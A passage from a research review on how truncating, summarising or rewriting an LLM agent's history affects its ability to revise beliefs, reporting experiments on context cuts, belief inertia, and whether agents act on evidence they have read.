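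The same cut can also help on one kind of task and hurt on another. In *When History Is Multimodal*, Su, Pang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash discard its older history whenever its input reached 64,000 tokens. Accuracy rose from 59.8% to 71.3% on difficult web searches in English, but fell from 27.3% to 24.7% on searches that also required images. Keeping the old images in a compact visual record raised accuracy on the image searches to 31.7%. Su and colleagues suggest that discarding the history helps by letting the agent try again after a bad start, but they did not test this explanation.

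### Facts that an agent can't look up again

Lencevicius (2026), in *When the Harness Decides Success*, built a test called PersistGym-lite to measure what a cut costs when the agent can recover the missing information and when it can't. In each episode, the model sees a fact at one step and needs it at a later one, where it must choose among ten options. Routine steps fill the time in between. The episodes vary in three ways:

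- The model either sees the fact directly or has to work it out from clues.
- In some episodes it can look the fact or the clues up again, at the cost of a step. In others it can't.
- When the model has to choose, the evidence is either near enough to fall inside a window of recent turns or too far back.

This gives eight kinds of episode, with 200 of each. The main model, a low-cost reasoning model called GPT-6 Luna, played every episode once with its full history and once with only the most recent turns, up to 24,000 tokens.

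Lencevicius first ran two checks on 160 episodes each. When the harness restated the evidence at the moment of choice, the model was right every time, so it could use the fact. When the harness withheld the evidence, the model was right 19 times (12%), close to the 10% expected from guessing, so it had no other way to find the answer. Lencevicius repeated the checks and then the main comparison with Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from another company, which was right in all 160 episodes with the evidence restated and in none with it withheld.

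These are the results for facts that the model saw directly and that lay outside the window:

| Model | Lookup available | Correct with full history | Correct with recent turns only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Yes | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| GPT-6 Luna | No | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | 198 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

When the evidence was far back in the history and the model couldn't look it up, GPT-6 Luna did no better than chance. Lencevicius points out that the design guarantees this failure. The finding is that the same cut did no harm, beyond requiring extra effort, when a lookup was available. Both models used the lookup, GPT-6 Luna 201 times in 200 episodes and Claude once in each. The cut also did no harm when the evidence was near.

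Once the fact was gone, Claude never chose any of the ten options, while GPT-6 Luna nearly always guessed, so Claude's score of 0 doesn't mean that it lost more than GPT-6 Luna did. In a test of belief revision, an agent that stops because it lacks information would get the same score as one that keeps editing the wrong file, unless the experimenter counts the two separately.

PersistGym-lite can't show any relief from crowding, because the models already scored almost perfectly with the full history. It also makes recovery easy, since the model can see from the choice which fact is missing. The debugging agent, by contrast, may not know that it ever discovered anything about the port. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) raises the related problem that an agent can't detect a summary's errors from the summary alone.

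Lencevicius also tried two ways of preserving the fact. One was an instruction to repeat anything worth carrying forward, which raised GPT-6 Luna's score from 7.5% to 28.5%. The model wrote the fact down in only 21.5% of episodes, but used it in all of those episodes.

The second method replaced the dropped turns with a summary and kept the note-taking instruction. The model succeeded in 92% of episodes where it had worked out the fact from clues, but only 43% of those where it had seen the fact directly. This result is exploratory and comes from one model, but it suggests a danger for tests of belief revision. A summary might keep the debugging agent's conclusion that the file is to blame and omit the list of files that contradicts it.

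### Dropping or summarising turns in a game

Lencevicius also studied ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games in which the player has to discover the rules. Its Standard harness drops the oldest turns when the history grows too long. It invites the model to take notes but does not send back the model's earlier reasoning. The other harness, Provider Adapter, summarises old turns and sends back the reasoning, but does not invite the model to take notes.

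Lencevicius changed one component at a time to find out why models score much higher with the second harness. Gemini 3.8 Flash played four games, with one counted run per setting. Scores range from 0 to 100 and depend on how many levels the model clears and how efficiently.

| Game | Drop old turns, with notes | Summarise, with notes | Summarise, no notes | Summarise, with earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
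| FT09 | 18.1 | 100.0 | 18.1 | 100.0 |
| SB26 | 5.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| R11L | 6.5 | 11.2 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| CD82 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 13.0 | 73.0 |
| Mean | 9.2 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them raised the score in all four games and closed 86% of the gap between the two harnesses. Removing the invitation to take notes then lowered the score by 27 points, and sending back the earlier reasoning added 36. One would expect these results if the agent needed what it had learned about the rules in earlier turns.

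The direction of the first change is more reliable than its size, because the model scored 58 and 18 in two plays of FT09 with the same Standard harness. The summarising version also let the history reach 175,000 tokens before shortening it, while the Standard harness started dropping turns at 175,000 characters. A token usually covers more than one character, so the summarising version probably kept more of the original history.

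The contribution of the earlier reasoning is even less certain. Lencevicius replaced one FT09 run in the third column after changing the size limit for summaries. The original run scored 71, and its replacement scored 18. If the original were counted, sending back the reasoning would account for 35% of the difference instead of 57%. Lencevicius discloses all this, and also that he chose the games partly because the published difference between the harnesses was large.

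### Does a steeper decline rule out crowding?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found that success fell faster with a compressed history than with an unchanged one. The paper concludes that agents fail because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. That would be reasonable if the compression had removed only clutter.

The three tasks in this comparison were updating account balances, tracking a variable and editing a string, and in each the agent needs the results of its earlier work. The compressed version gave the agent a window of recent turns and some carried-over state. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* itself describes this version as removing information the agent had generated, so that it "loses the scaffold of its own prior reasoning".

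An invented example shows how this could produce a steeper decline even if crowding were the only problem with the full history. Suppose crowding causes an error in 3% of steps. Compression eliminates these errors but leaves out something the agent needs in 6% of steps. If one error ruins the task, the chances of success after 16 steps are:

full history: 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

compressed history: 0.94¹⁶ ≈ 37%

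The compressed agent declines faster, even though crowding caused every failure with the full history. Lossless compression would have raised success to 100%.

The paper's third condition doesn't resolve this. It delivered all the operations in a single message, with no added filler, although the paper calls it "padded". Success declined at about the same rate as with one operation per turn, which is evidence against the multi-turn format as the cause. However, longer tasks meant more text in both conditions, and the only condition that limited the text also removed the agent's working.

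The researchers could have separated the two by keeping the number of operations fixed and adding irrelevant text, or by compressing the history while supplying the correct balances at every turn. The nine models, which include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, date from 2024 and 2025. The comparison left out the study's one task with real tool calls. The results show that this kind of compression can hurt performance, but they are little help in estimating how much crowding there was.

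### Which parts of the history matter?

In one test, restoring an agent's early plan recovered little of the success lost when the history was cut. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, ran Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on household tasks in a text simulation. They asked the agent for a plan near the start and then ran 30 tasks five times under each of four policies. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. With only the system prompt and the four latest messages, it succeeded in 22.0%. Adding the plan back gave 20.7%, and occasional reminders of it gave 24.7%.

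Losing the plan therefore probably doesn't explain much of the drop. The cut also removed the agent's earlier actions and what it had seen in each room. Mehta and Datta warn against attributing the drop to the plan. They kept only the totals for each policy, so we can't calculate how much the results vary between tasks.

Their main experiment measured how much the plan still influenced the model's internal activity. They replayed the same run with and without the plan and compared the two just before each action. On a scale where 0 means no difference, the average difference was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The first action and the reasoning behind it already reflected the plan and appeared in both versions from then on, so the drop doesn't mean an agent can safely lose the plan after one step.

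Coding agents can often do without old tool outputs. Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, replaced every output more than ten turns old with a short placeholder and kept all of the agent's reasoning and actions. This removed a lot of text, since tool outputs made up about 84% of a typical turn. Across five model setups, the share of 500 real software problems solved changed by between −4.0 and +2.8 percentage points. Only the 4-point loss, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, was statistically significant. Whether the other changes are small enough to call the cut harmless depends on how large a loss one had decided to accept beforehand.

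The losses were small, probably because the files were still there. An agent that needed an old output could open the file or run the test again, as in the recoverable episodes of PersistGym-lite. Its reasoning and actions also showed what it had already tried.

But the right window depends on the harness. When Lindenbauer and colleagues used a ten-turn window with a second harness, OpenHands, performance dropped sharply and recovered only when they widened the window to 58 turns. They suspect that OpenHands keeps failed retries in the history, which leaves less room for useful turns.

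*When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* did roughly the opposite, deleting selected old reasoning and keeping the actions, tool calls and observations. The average score on 260 tasks rose slightly, from 0.699 to 0.718. Mehta and Datta's cut removed both reasoning and observations, but an agent may be able to do without one if it keeps the other, because its reasoning often repeats what it observed and its observations show the results of what it decided.

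A comparison with the full history can also go wrong if the full history doesn't fit. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared four ways of shortening the history with a version that simply ended the run when the context window filled up. These are their averages for four models on the same 500 software problems:

| Context window (tokens) | Unshortened runs that overflowed | Gain from shortening |
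|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 78.7% | 35.7 points |
| 128,000 | 8.7% | 2.7 points |

Most of the gain came from letting the agent finish. An experimenter who saw only the first row could take 35.7 points as evidence of severe crowding.

Fan and colleagues also let agents retrieve tool outputs that the harness had hidden. This raised success in 15 of 32 comparisons, lowered it in 14 and made no difference in 3. Most models almost never used the option, so they either didn't need the old outputs or found the information some other way.

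### Recent turns or relevant ones

Keeping more turns doesn't help if the needed information lies much further back. Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, studied 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion. A model replied to 1,533 of the users' messages with different amounts of context, and a judging model scored how well each reply matched a reference reply, from 0 to 2:

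| Context | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.431 |
| Last three messages | 1.622 |
| Last ten messages | 1.625 |
| Ten messages from a keyword search | 1.426 |
| The exact messages recorded as relevant | 1.763 |

Extending the history from three messages to ten barely helped. Only 3.4% of a random sample of messages depended on anything outside the current thread, but for those that did, the furthest message needed was typically 2,157 messages back, beyond the reach of any ordinary window. On 167 items where the reference reply drew on material from outside the thread, replies scored 0.455 higher when the model was given the exact messages it needed than when it was given the last three.

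The exact messages had an unfair advantage because the reference replies were written from them. In the random sample, 96% of the improvement over using only the last three messages came from cases that needed no memory. The study also didn't test the full conversation, so it can't show whether a long history would have crowded out the relevant messages. It does show that two windows can give the same result because both leave out the same important fact. An experimenter who tries several values of *k* and sees no change should check for this.

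### When a cut is harmless

*AMBER* (2026), a paper on training web agents, requires an agent with a shortened history to act approximately as it would with the full history. This is a sensible goal for saving money but not for studying crowding, because if the full history makes the debugging agent ignore its test result, a shortened history that preserves its behaviour will make it ignore the result too.

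A better standard is whether the two histories justify the same belief. Bayes' rule can be split into the turns the experimenter keeps and those the experimenter drops:

odds given the full history = odds given the kept turns × likelihood ratio of the dropped turns

If that ratio is 1 given the kept turns, the cut loses no information about the file. The ratio is 1 for irrelevant material and for material that only repeats the kept turns.

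Suppose the dropped turns include the evidence that raised the agent's confidence in its diagnosis from 50% to 90%, a likelihood ratio of 9. After a contrary report from a tool that is right 95% of the time, the full history justifies a confidence of 32%, but the kept turns justify only 5%. An agent that abandons the file more readily after this cut may be reasoning equally well in both cases, but from different evidence.

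Even then, the cut may not affect the decision. If there is only one other suspect, the agent should investigate it at either level of confidence. If there are half a dozen, the difference in confidence could change which one the agent should investigate first.

A cut can also be harmless because the agent can look up what it lost. But if the experimenter asks for only one next step, the agent may use that step for the lookup, so the experimenter should let it continue for a few more steps before scoring its choice. In a closed-loop run, the agent must have the information, or a way to recover it, at every later decision that needs it.

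Experimenters can't always tell in advance which old turns matter, but they can estimate the loss by adding a short list of facts from the dropped turns to both histories. Suppose the earlier invented example, where responsiveness was 25 points with the full history and 35 with the last three turns, continues like this:

| History | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 25 | 30 |
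| Last three turns | 35 | 55 |

With the list in both histories, the agent scores 25 points higher with the shorter one (55 − 30), which estimates the relief from crowding. The list adds 20 points to the short history, but it also adds 5 to the full history, which had lost nothing, so the estimated loss from missing information is 15 points (20 − 5). Subtracting this loss from the relief gives the original net gain of 10 points.

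The list should include the port conflict, the failed timeout change and the original reason for suspecting the file. It shouldn't include the test result or whether the file is still a suspect, since that would reveal the answer. If the list leaves out something that would have helped the agent that has the short history, the estimates of relief and loss will both be too low by the same amount.

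## Is the harm due to the length of the history or to what it says?

Cutting the debugging agent's history to the last three turns makes the input much shorter, but it also removes more than thirty turns of edits and remarks that treat the configuration file as the cause. If the agent then makes better use of the test result, either change could be responsible. The right repair depends on which one it was. Shorter logs might help if the problem is length, but they wouldn't help an agent that keeps rereading its own wrong diagnosis.

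To separate the two, an experimenter can add a third history that is as long as the full one but says nothing relevant. In the invented example used earlier, responsiveness (R) was 25 points with the full history and 35 with the last three turns. Suppose it is 33 when the experimenter keeps the last three turns and replaces everything older with neutral text of the same length. Then:

effect of content = R(neutral) − R(full) = 33 − 25 = 8 points

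effect of length = R(short) − R(neutral) = 35 − 33 = 2 points

The 8 points are a net effect, because the neutral text also replaces anything useful in the old turns. Other replacements change less of the content, and each introduces an oddity of its own:

| Change to the old turns | What stays the same | What it tests | New oddity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text of equal length | Length | Whether the content matters | The filler is repetitive or out of place |
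| Shuffled turns | Length and wording | Whether the order matters | Results can appear before the actions that produced them |
| Another run's history | Length and general appearance | Whether this run's events matter | The history doesn't fit the current situation |
| Only the model's own words removed | Actions and tool results | Whether the model's remarks matter | The history is shorter, and actions appear without reasons |
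| The same words attributed to someone else | Wording and most of the length | Whether apparent authorship matters | A different source may deserve more or less trust |

Every version should end with the same last few turns, including the contrary evidence. Shuffling is the least informative test of content, because it moves the wrong diagnosis without removing it from the input.

### Replacing a model's earlier answers

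Li and colleagues used neutral text of equal length in conversations that gave the model a task one piece at a time. The tasks included function calls, code, database queries and school mathematics, and the five models included GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V3.2. The researchers kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. The user's messages contained the whole task, so the edit removed only what the model had added.

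Removing the model's earlier replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations by 2.7 points out of 100, from 55.0 to 57.7. The effect varied widely by task and model. Scores rose by 22.3 points on function calls but fell by 13.3 on code, perhaps because an early draft gives the model something to build on. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 14.9 points lower, while the other four models scored higher. Where answers were either right or wrong, the removal turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

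To check whether the shorter input explained the gain, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Across the 264 conversations compared, scores rose by 6.9 points with the single word and 6.8 with the repeated word. The gain therefore seems to have come from removing what the replies said.

Length could still account for a few points, since the 95% interval for the difference between the two versions runs from −3.9 to +3.5. The researchers matched word counts rather than token counts, and a check on Qwen3-14B showed that the token counts differed substantially. The model's replies were also fairly short, limited to 1,000 tokens each, and there were typically about six before the last one. Du and colleagues saw harm from length alone with up to 30,000 tokens of filler, so the matched comparison doesn't rule out such harm in a long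 agent run.

For 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, the researchers also compared both edits with an unedited rerun of the last reply. Scores were 35.8 points higher with the single word and 36.7 points higher with the repeated word. The gains are large partly because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, where the earlier replies were more likely to be harmful.

The researchers edited one reply at a time in 237 conversations. On average, 31.5% of a conversation's edits raised the final score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. At least one edit helped in 151 conversations, though luck probably explains some of these improvements, because each conversation got several new attempts. When they compared 219 edits with unedited reruns, 57 did better, 127 did the same and 35 did worse.

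A reply's distance from the end of the conversation had almost no correlation (−0.005) with whether replacing it helped. Keeping only the last few turns is therefore a crude way to remove harmful replies, since it discards helpful early ones and keeps harmful recent ones.

### After a wrong turn, almost any history does harm

*MOON* (2026), a study of robot navigation, found that the content of the history could matter very little. It tested four models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that steer a simulated robot through buildings by following written directions. The models receive the current camera image and a history of earlier ones. Removing the history raised the success rate from 13.7% to 28.6% when the robot had just strayed more than two metres from its route, but lowered it from 76.0% to 48.3% when the robot was still on its route.

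The researchers then tried other histories at 779 points where the robot had strayed at least ten steps earlier. With no history, the models succeeded 26.3% of the time. This is how far each history fell short of that:

| History | Shortfall in success |
|---|---|
| The full history | 13.2 points |
| The full history, shuffled | 13.0 points |
| A full-length history from another building | 12.5 points |
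| The history up to the wrong turn | 10.0 points |
| Copies of the current image | 8.7 points |
| Visual noise | 7.7 points |
| The last two steps | 3.5 points |

Removing the images recorded after the wrong turn recovered only about 3 of the 13.2 points, so those images were not the main problem. Removing them also left a gap between the last image in the history and the current one, but this gap probably wasn't the reason the recovery was so small. When the researchers created similar gaps in the histories of robots still on their routes, the models did 9 to 27 points better than with no history.

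After a wrong turn, shuffling the history or replacing it with one from another building made almost no difference. On the route, shuffling lowered performance by 5 to 11 points and using another building's history lowered it by 6 to 20, so the models evidently used the content of their history when it was helpful. The researchers treated pooled differences of up to 5 points as equivalent, but they chose that margin after seeing the results.

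The history seems to do harm by making the robot keep moving ahead. When the robot had just stepped forward and strayed from its route, a program that knew the shortest path would have continued without turning 2% of the time. The models did so 48% of the time with their own history, 46% with a history from another building and 11% with no history. The paper suggests that this habit comes from training on expert demonstrations, in which a long history nearly always means that the robot is on course.

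Timing also matters more than the amount of history removed. With a fifth model, clearing the history whenever a trained detector classified the robot as lost raised overall success from 63.8% to 65.6%. Clearing it equally often at random moments lowered success to 58.2%.

### How both results can be true

The calculation from the start of this section applies to both studies. In the 264 conversations, removing the content of the earlier replies accounts for 6.8 of the 6.9 points gained, and shortening them accounts for 0.1. In the navigation study, the split depends on which neutral history is used. With visual noise, length accounts for 7.7 points of the 13.2-point shortfall and content for 5.5. With another building's history, length accounts for 12.5 points and content for 0.7.

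The second split is misleading if "length" means only the amount of input. Unlike noise, a history from another building still shows a robot moving along a route, which may make the model more likely to keep going. Two of the four models also received a fixed sample of seven or eight past images however long the run had been, so beyond that point a longer history covered more time without adding input.

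Li and colleagues' models could read and reuse specific wrong answers, so it makes sense that replacing those answers helped. The navigation models had no written diagnosis to reuse, and they had learned from demonstrations that rarely went wrong.

The debugging agent could be misled both by its written claims that the configuration file is to blame and by its repeated edits to that file. Deleting the claims might not help if the agent is mainly continuing the pattern of edits. An experimenter could test this by replacing the older turns, in separate trials, with equally long histories from two other debugging runs, one that kept editing a single file and one that moved between files. If the agent returns to the configuration file more often after the repetitive history, the pattern itself is harmful.

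### Sticking to an earlier answer

Contextual inertia is the tendency to hold on to earlier reasoning. It is easiest to compare with turn 41 when the new information corrects the old. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving models mathematics problems with some wrong figures, which the user then corrected one by one. The models, which had 3 to 7 billion parameters, solved 59% to 81% of these problems.

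For conversations that revealed a problem piece by piece, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reasoning of the previous one. Most followed it closely, and the distribution of ratings was similar for right and wrong answers. The models therefore seem to reuse earlier reasoning without checking whether it is sound. However, a good solution often needs only one new number, so close similarity to the earlier reasoning isn't in itself an error.

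Chen and colleagues then trained the models to answer as they would if all the correct information came in one message. On the problems with corrected figures, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 66.9% to 82.2%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, did just as well (83.6%).

After the special training, final answers still closely followed earlier ones in conversations that the original model had handled well, but followed them less closely in conversations it had got wrong. Training hadn't shortened the conversations, so length alone can't have prevented the models from revising their answers.

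### The same search results, from two sources

Does it matter that a model sees the earlier step as its own? Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, tested this with web searches. In 245 cases the search results were clearly irrelevant, so the model should have searched again. In another 209, at least one result looked relevant, so it should have opened a page. The model saw the results either as the outcome of its own search or as reference material from outside. These are the shares of correct choices:

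| Model | Irrelevant results, own search | Irrelevant results, outside material | Relevant results, own search | Relevant results, outside material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.1% | 87.4% | 97.6% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.8% | 81.6% | 95.2% | 91.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 62.4% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.4% | 59.2% | 97.6% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 25.3% | 100.0% | 91.9% |
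| Qwen3-max | 26.1% | 41.2% | 97.6% | 96.7% |

All six models were better at rejecting irrelevant results when the results came from outside. The results and the task were the same in both versions, so neither length nor the content of the results explains the difference.

But every model was also worse at opening relevant pages when the search results came from outside. Presenting a search as the model's own made it more likely to open a page, whether or not the results were relevant. Zhang and colleagues also note this and attribute it to the model's commitment to its own query. The format could also be responsible, if models have learned that opening a page usually follows a search.

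The models may therefore not have judged the results much better when they came from outside. If GPT-4.1 searched again whenever it failed to open a relevant page, its odds of searching again were about 10 times as high for irrelevant results as for relevant ones when the search was its own, and about 9 times as high when the results came from outside. This odds ratio also fell for Claude, but rose for DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen. GPT-4.1 does seem to have judged outside results much better if we compare the difference in rates instead. Its rate of searching again was 18 points higher for irrelevant results than for relevant ones when the search was its own, and 45 points higher when the results came from outside.

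In a third version, the models judged the results in a separate prompt without the agent's history. GPT-4.1 rejected 86.9% of irrelevant results and opened 96.2% of relevant pages, a clear improvement on any scale. Claude and Gemini rejected fewer irrelevant results here than when the results came from outside. The separate prompt also includes an explicit question about relevance, so the gains don't come only from removing the history.

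Qwen3-max wrote all the queries, including those labeled as the models' own, so the experiment tests the effect of the label. A model might be less likely to abandon a query it had reached through its own reasoning, or a diagnosis it had defended for thirty-five turns.

### Removing only the reasoning

Deleting an agent's old reasoning while keeping its actions and tool results changes both the content and the length of the history. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* offers some evidence that the improvement from deletion doesn't depend on the amount deleted. On 80 tasks, deleting a random 5% of the reasoning raised the average score from 0.627 to 0.680, and deleting 40% raised it to 0.676. If shorter input had caused the gain, deleting eight times as much should have helped more. But the two gains could also be similar because the original agent's score was low by chance.

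On the full set of 260 tasks, selective deletion raised the average score slightly, but only because security tasks improved by 22.9 points on a 100-point scale. Scores on code, office and web tasks fell by 2 to 6 points.

Smaller tests in fixed situations suggest that old reasoning matters most when it is the only record of something the agent has worked out. In one situation, the agent scored 0.872 both with all its earlier reasoning and with only the latest part. It scored 0.760 without the latest part and 0.675 with no earlier reasoning. In another situation, where the agent had already written its code to a file, deleting its reasoning did not change the score.

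For the debugging agent, this change to the history would remove the remark that the configuration still looks wrong but leave the agent's repeated edits to the same file. If the agent then edited the file again, it might have inferred the old diagnosis from its earlier edits.

### A short history that contains a mistake

Even a very short input can preserve an error. *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner et al., 2025) replaces an agent's whole history with a written statement of its beliefs. After every observation, the model updates the statement using only the previous statement, its last action and the new observation. It then chooses its next action from the updated statement alone.

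The researchers tried this with three models on five tasks, including word and number puzzles and a simulated customer service job. By step 20, the statements averaged 21% to 52% of the length of the full history, depending on the model. Compared with agents that kept the full history, success fell by up to 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50% for DeepSeek V3 and 58% for DeepSeek R1. Where the loss was large, agents that wrote belief statements and also kept the full history generally did better, so writing down a belief wasn't the main problem. They traced many of the losses to statements that omitted something or contained a mistake, which the agent then carried forward.

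In one game of Mastermind, for example, DeepSeek R1 had to find a secret four-digit code, which was 4518. It had correctly worked out that the code began with 45 and the other two digits were a 1, 2 or 3 and a 7 or 8, in either order. It guessed 4517 and learned that exactly three digits were correct and in the right place. That left 4518, 4527 and 4537. But R1 referred to feedback it had never received, concluded that the last digit was 7, and listed only 4527 and 4537. It also wrongly stated that the code contained no 1 or 8.

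If R1 guesses 4527 next, it will learn that only two digits are in the right place, which rules out both codes on its list. It can then tell that its statement is wrong, but not which part, because the feedback on its earlier guesses is gone. The statement still excludes two digits that are in the code. Lidayan and colleagues found that models correct themselves when observations contradict their beliefs, but sometimes too late to win. With the full history, an agent can notice such a mistake sooner and work out the possibilities again from the original feedback.

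An agent that keeps a wrong belief when given a short input may lack the evidence it needs to find its mistake. A test of whether the agent will revise its belief should therefore include the original observations.

Training can make belief statements more reliable. Lidayan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a similar game with three-character codes. The trained model averaged 9.7 wrong guesses per game when it saw its full history and 10.8 when it saw only a belief statement. When training also rewarded statements that correctly listed the remaining possibilities, the statement-only average fell to 9.0.

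## Was the evidence read, believed or acted on?

Suppose the debugging agent edits the configuration file again even when it sees only the last three turns. It may have misread the list of loaded files, or read it correctly without noticing that the list rules out its diagnosis. It may have noticed the conflict and kept the diagnosis anyway, or rejected the diagnosis and still edited the file. A clearer tool output might fix a misreading, but it wouldn't help an agent that had already rejected the diagnosis.

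An experimenter can test each step by stopping the run just after the test result arrives:

| Step | Measurement | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the evidence | "Which files does the service load?" | The answer matches the list |
| Seeing the conflict | "Is this result consistent with the configuration file causing the fault?" | The agent says no |
| Revising the belief | "How likely is it that the configuration file is causing the fault?" | The probability is much lower than just before the test |
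| Acting on the revision | No question; the agent takes its next step | The agent investigates something else |

An edit that only undoes the agent's earlier changes to the file shouldn't count as a failure at the last step.

Each question should go to a separate copy of the run, and the copy that acts should get no question. Asking about the list tells the agent that the list matters, and the agent's answer then sits right before its next decision. If one copy gets all the questions, answering the first may fix the failure that the others are meant to detect.

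When separate copies of the agent are tested, no single copy shows the whole chain from reading to acting, but the rates still put limits on how often each step fails. Suppose 98% of copies list the files correctly, 90% recognise the conflict, 50% lower their probability enough and 45% leave the file alone. If the questions reveal what the agent would have noticed unasked, then in at least 40% of cases (90 − 50) it sees the conflict without lowering its probability enough. Transcripts rarely support even an estimate like this. For example, in the 19 failed multi-agent runs where an agent acknowledged contrary evidence and carried on, we know only that it had read the evidence.

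### Beliefs before and after an observation

In the household-task study of belief inertia, Wang and colleagues came close to this design for the third step. For each of their yes-or-no questions, asked before the action, after it and after the result, they compared how strongly the model favoured "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply. They then subtracted the preference the model showed when it saw the question with no history:

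belief score = *y* × [(yes − no, with the history) − (yes − no, without it)]

Here *y* is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so a positive score means the model leans towards the true answer.

The score was near zero before the action, strongly negative after it, and still negative after the result. The wrong belief was there before any result arrived, so it seems to have come from what the agent expected its latest action to do. The debugging agent's diagnosis is much older than this belief and may be harder or easier to give up.

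The researchers selected the 100 cases because the agent's next thought had ignored the observation, so the study can't show how often agents fail to update. The selection also makes the third score less informative. In a check of the method, the yes-or-no answers agreed with the agent's next thought in 92% to 96% of cases. If that thought is wrong in every selected case, the answer just before it will nearly always be wrong too. The first two scores are more informative because the selection didn't guarantee their results.

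Adding a correct description of the situation raised the agents' success rates and made the score positive. So the agents could often act on a correct belief once they had one, and the action step probably wasn't the main problem. The experiment can't separate the first three steps, because the description stated the conclusion, so the agents no longer had to interpret the observation or notice that it contradicted anything.

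When the researchers cut the histories to the last two turns, the agents still ignored the observation in 95% of cases. They don't report belief scores from before and after the observation for these short histories, so we can't calculate R(short). But a crowded history evidently wasn't necessary for most of these failures. The two remaining turns probably included the action that had produced the wrong expectation, so crowding by content is still possible. The agents in this part of the study were small models that the researchers had trained for the task.

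Their proposed remedy shows how asking an agent about its belief can change that belief. Before each action, the agent writes down what it expected, compares this with what it observed, and states an updated belief. On the same 100 cases, the belief score started negative, became positive during the comparison, and rose most when the agent stated its updated belief. Answering a consistency question requires much the same comparison. The remedy raised the success rate of DeepSeek V3.2, which had no special training, by 0.7 to 8 points, depending on the task and prompt. Some of this gain may have come from shorter input, because the belief statement replaced most of the history.

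### Finding every fact and missing the conclusion

A model can pass the reading test and still fail to work out what the evidence implies. In *What Can't Jev Decide?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model built to make quick decisions inside agent loops. Jev chooses from a given set of options in a single step, without writing any reasoning.

In one task, Jev read a log of users joining and leaving projects. It always answered correctly when asked what one user had done on a particular day, even in logs of 20,000 tokens. When asked which projects the user belonged to at the end, it began to make mistakes once the answer depended on two changes. With 16 changes, it was right only 53% to 80% of the time, depending on the length of the log. Of its 145 wrong answers, 134 gave the same user's project memberships from an earlier point in the log.

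These errors look like old beliefs surviving new evidence, but crowding explains them better. Yang and colleagues rearranged the logs with 16 changes to find the cause:

| Log | Correct final state |
|---|---|
| Original | 61% |
| Only the relevant user's entries | 100% |
| That user's entries together at the end, after the other users' entries | 64% |
| That user's entries together at the end, after essay text of the same length | 99% |

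Jev could combine 16 changes, but not when the input also contained similar entries about other people. Jev answered the question about a single day perfectly in the same crowded logs, so that question didn't reveal the problem.

Another experiment more closely resembles a case where the context contains both an old diagnosis and a new result. In it, a one-line summary of the user's projects left out the latest change. When the outdated answer was among the options, Jev chose it 61% to 100% of the time, even though the log contradicted it. Jev's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.83 on the original logs but only 0.53 after an outdated summary, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high stated probability is therefore poor evidence that a model has checked its belief against the input.

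Qwen3.8-27B did much better when it could reason first. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens, it gave the right final state for 77% of the questions with two or more changes when it had to choose in a single step, and for 96% with reasoning. It rejected 74% of the outdated summaries without reasoning and 95% with it. Experimenters should therefore allow the same amount of reasoning for a question as for an action. Otherwise, one copy of the agent might recognise a conflict only because it was allowed more reasoning.

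### Following the reasoning instead of the history

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested whether the actions of an agent that reasons before it acts depend on the evidence or on what the agent has just written. They used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The agent had to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. At the start, it saw which files were locked. Later messages reported that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out.

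In one experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote its reasoning for pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and the reasoning was then swapped within each pair. When the file was locked, the model never moved it with the reasoning written for that history. With the reasoning from the unlocked history, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as it moved the file when it was unlocked (45). Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same changed the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

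Qwen3.5-9B behaved similarly, moving the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs after the reasoning swap. But the swap had little effect on this model when the file's lock had changed since the start.

The action seems to follow the plan in the reasoning more than the facts stated there. When Mouseli and Moayedi edited only the statements about whether the file was locked, the model's answers about the lock shifted, but its action changed in only one pair. Similarly, the debugging agent could write that the service never loads the configuration file, but still plan to try one more timeout value and then do so.

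A correct belief also didn't guarantee a correct action. The researchers gave the models an accurate table of locked and unlocked files just before the command and didn't let them reason. The models could then say almost perfectly which files were locked. These are the shares of their attempts to move or delete a file that targeted a locked one:

| What came before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
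|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 40% |
| Accurate table | 32% | 16% |
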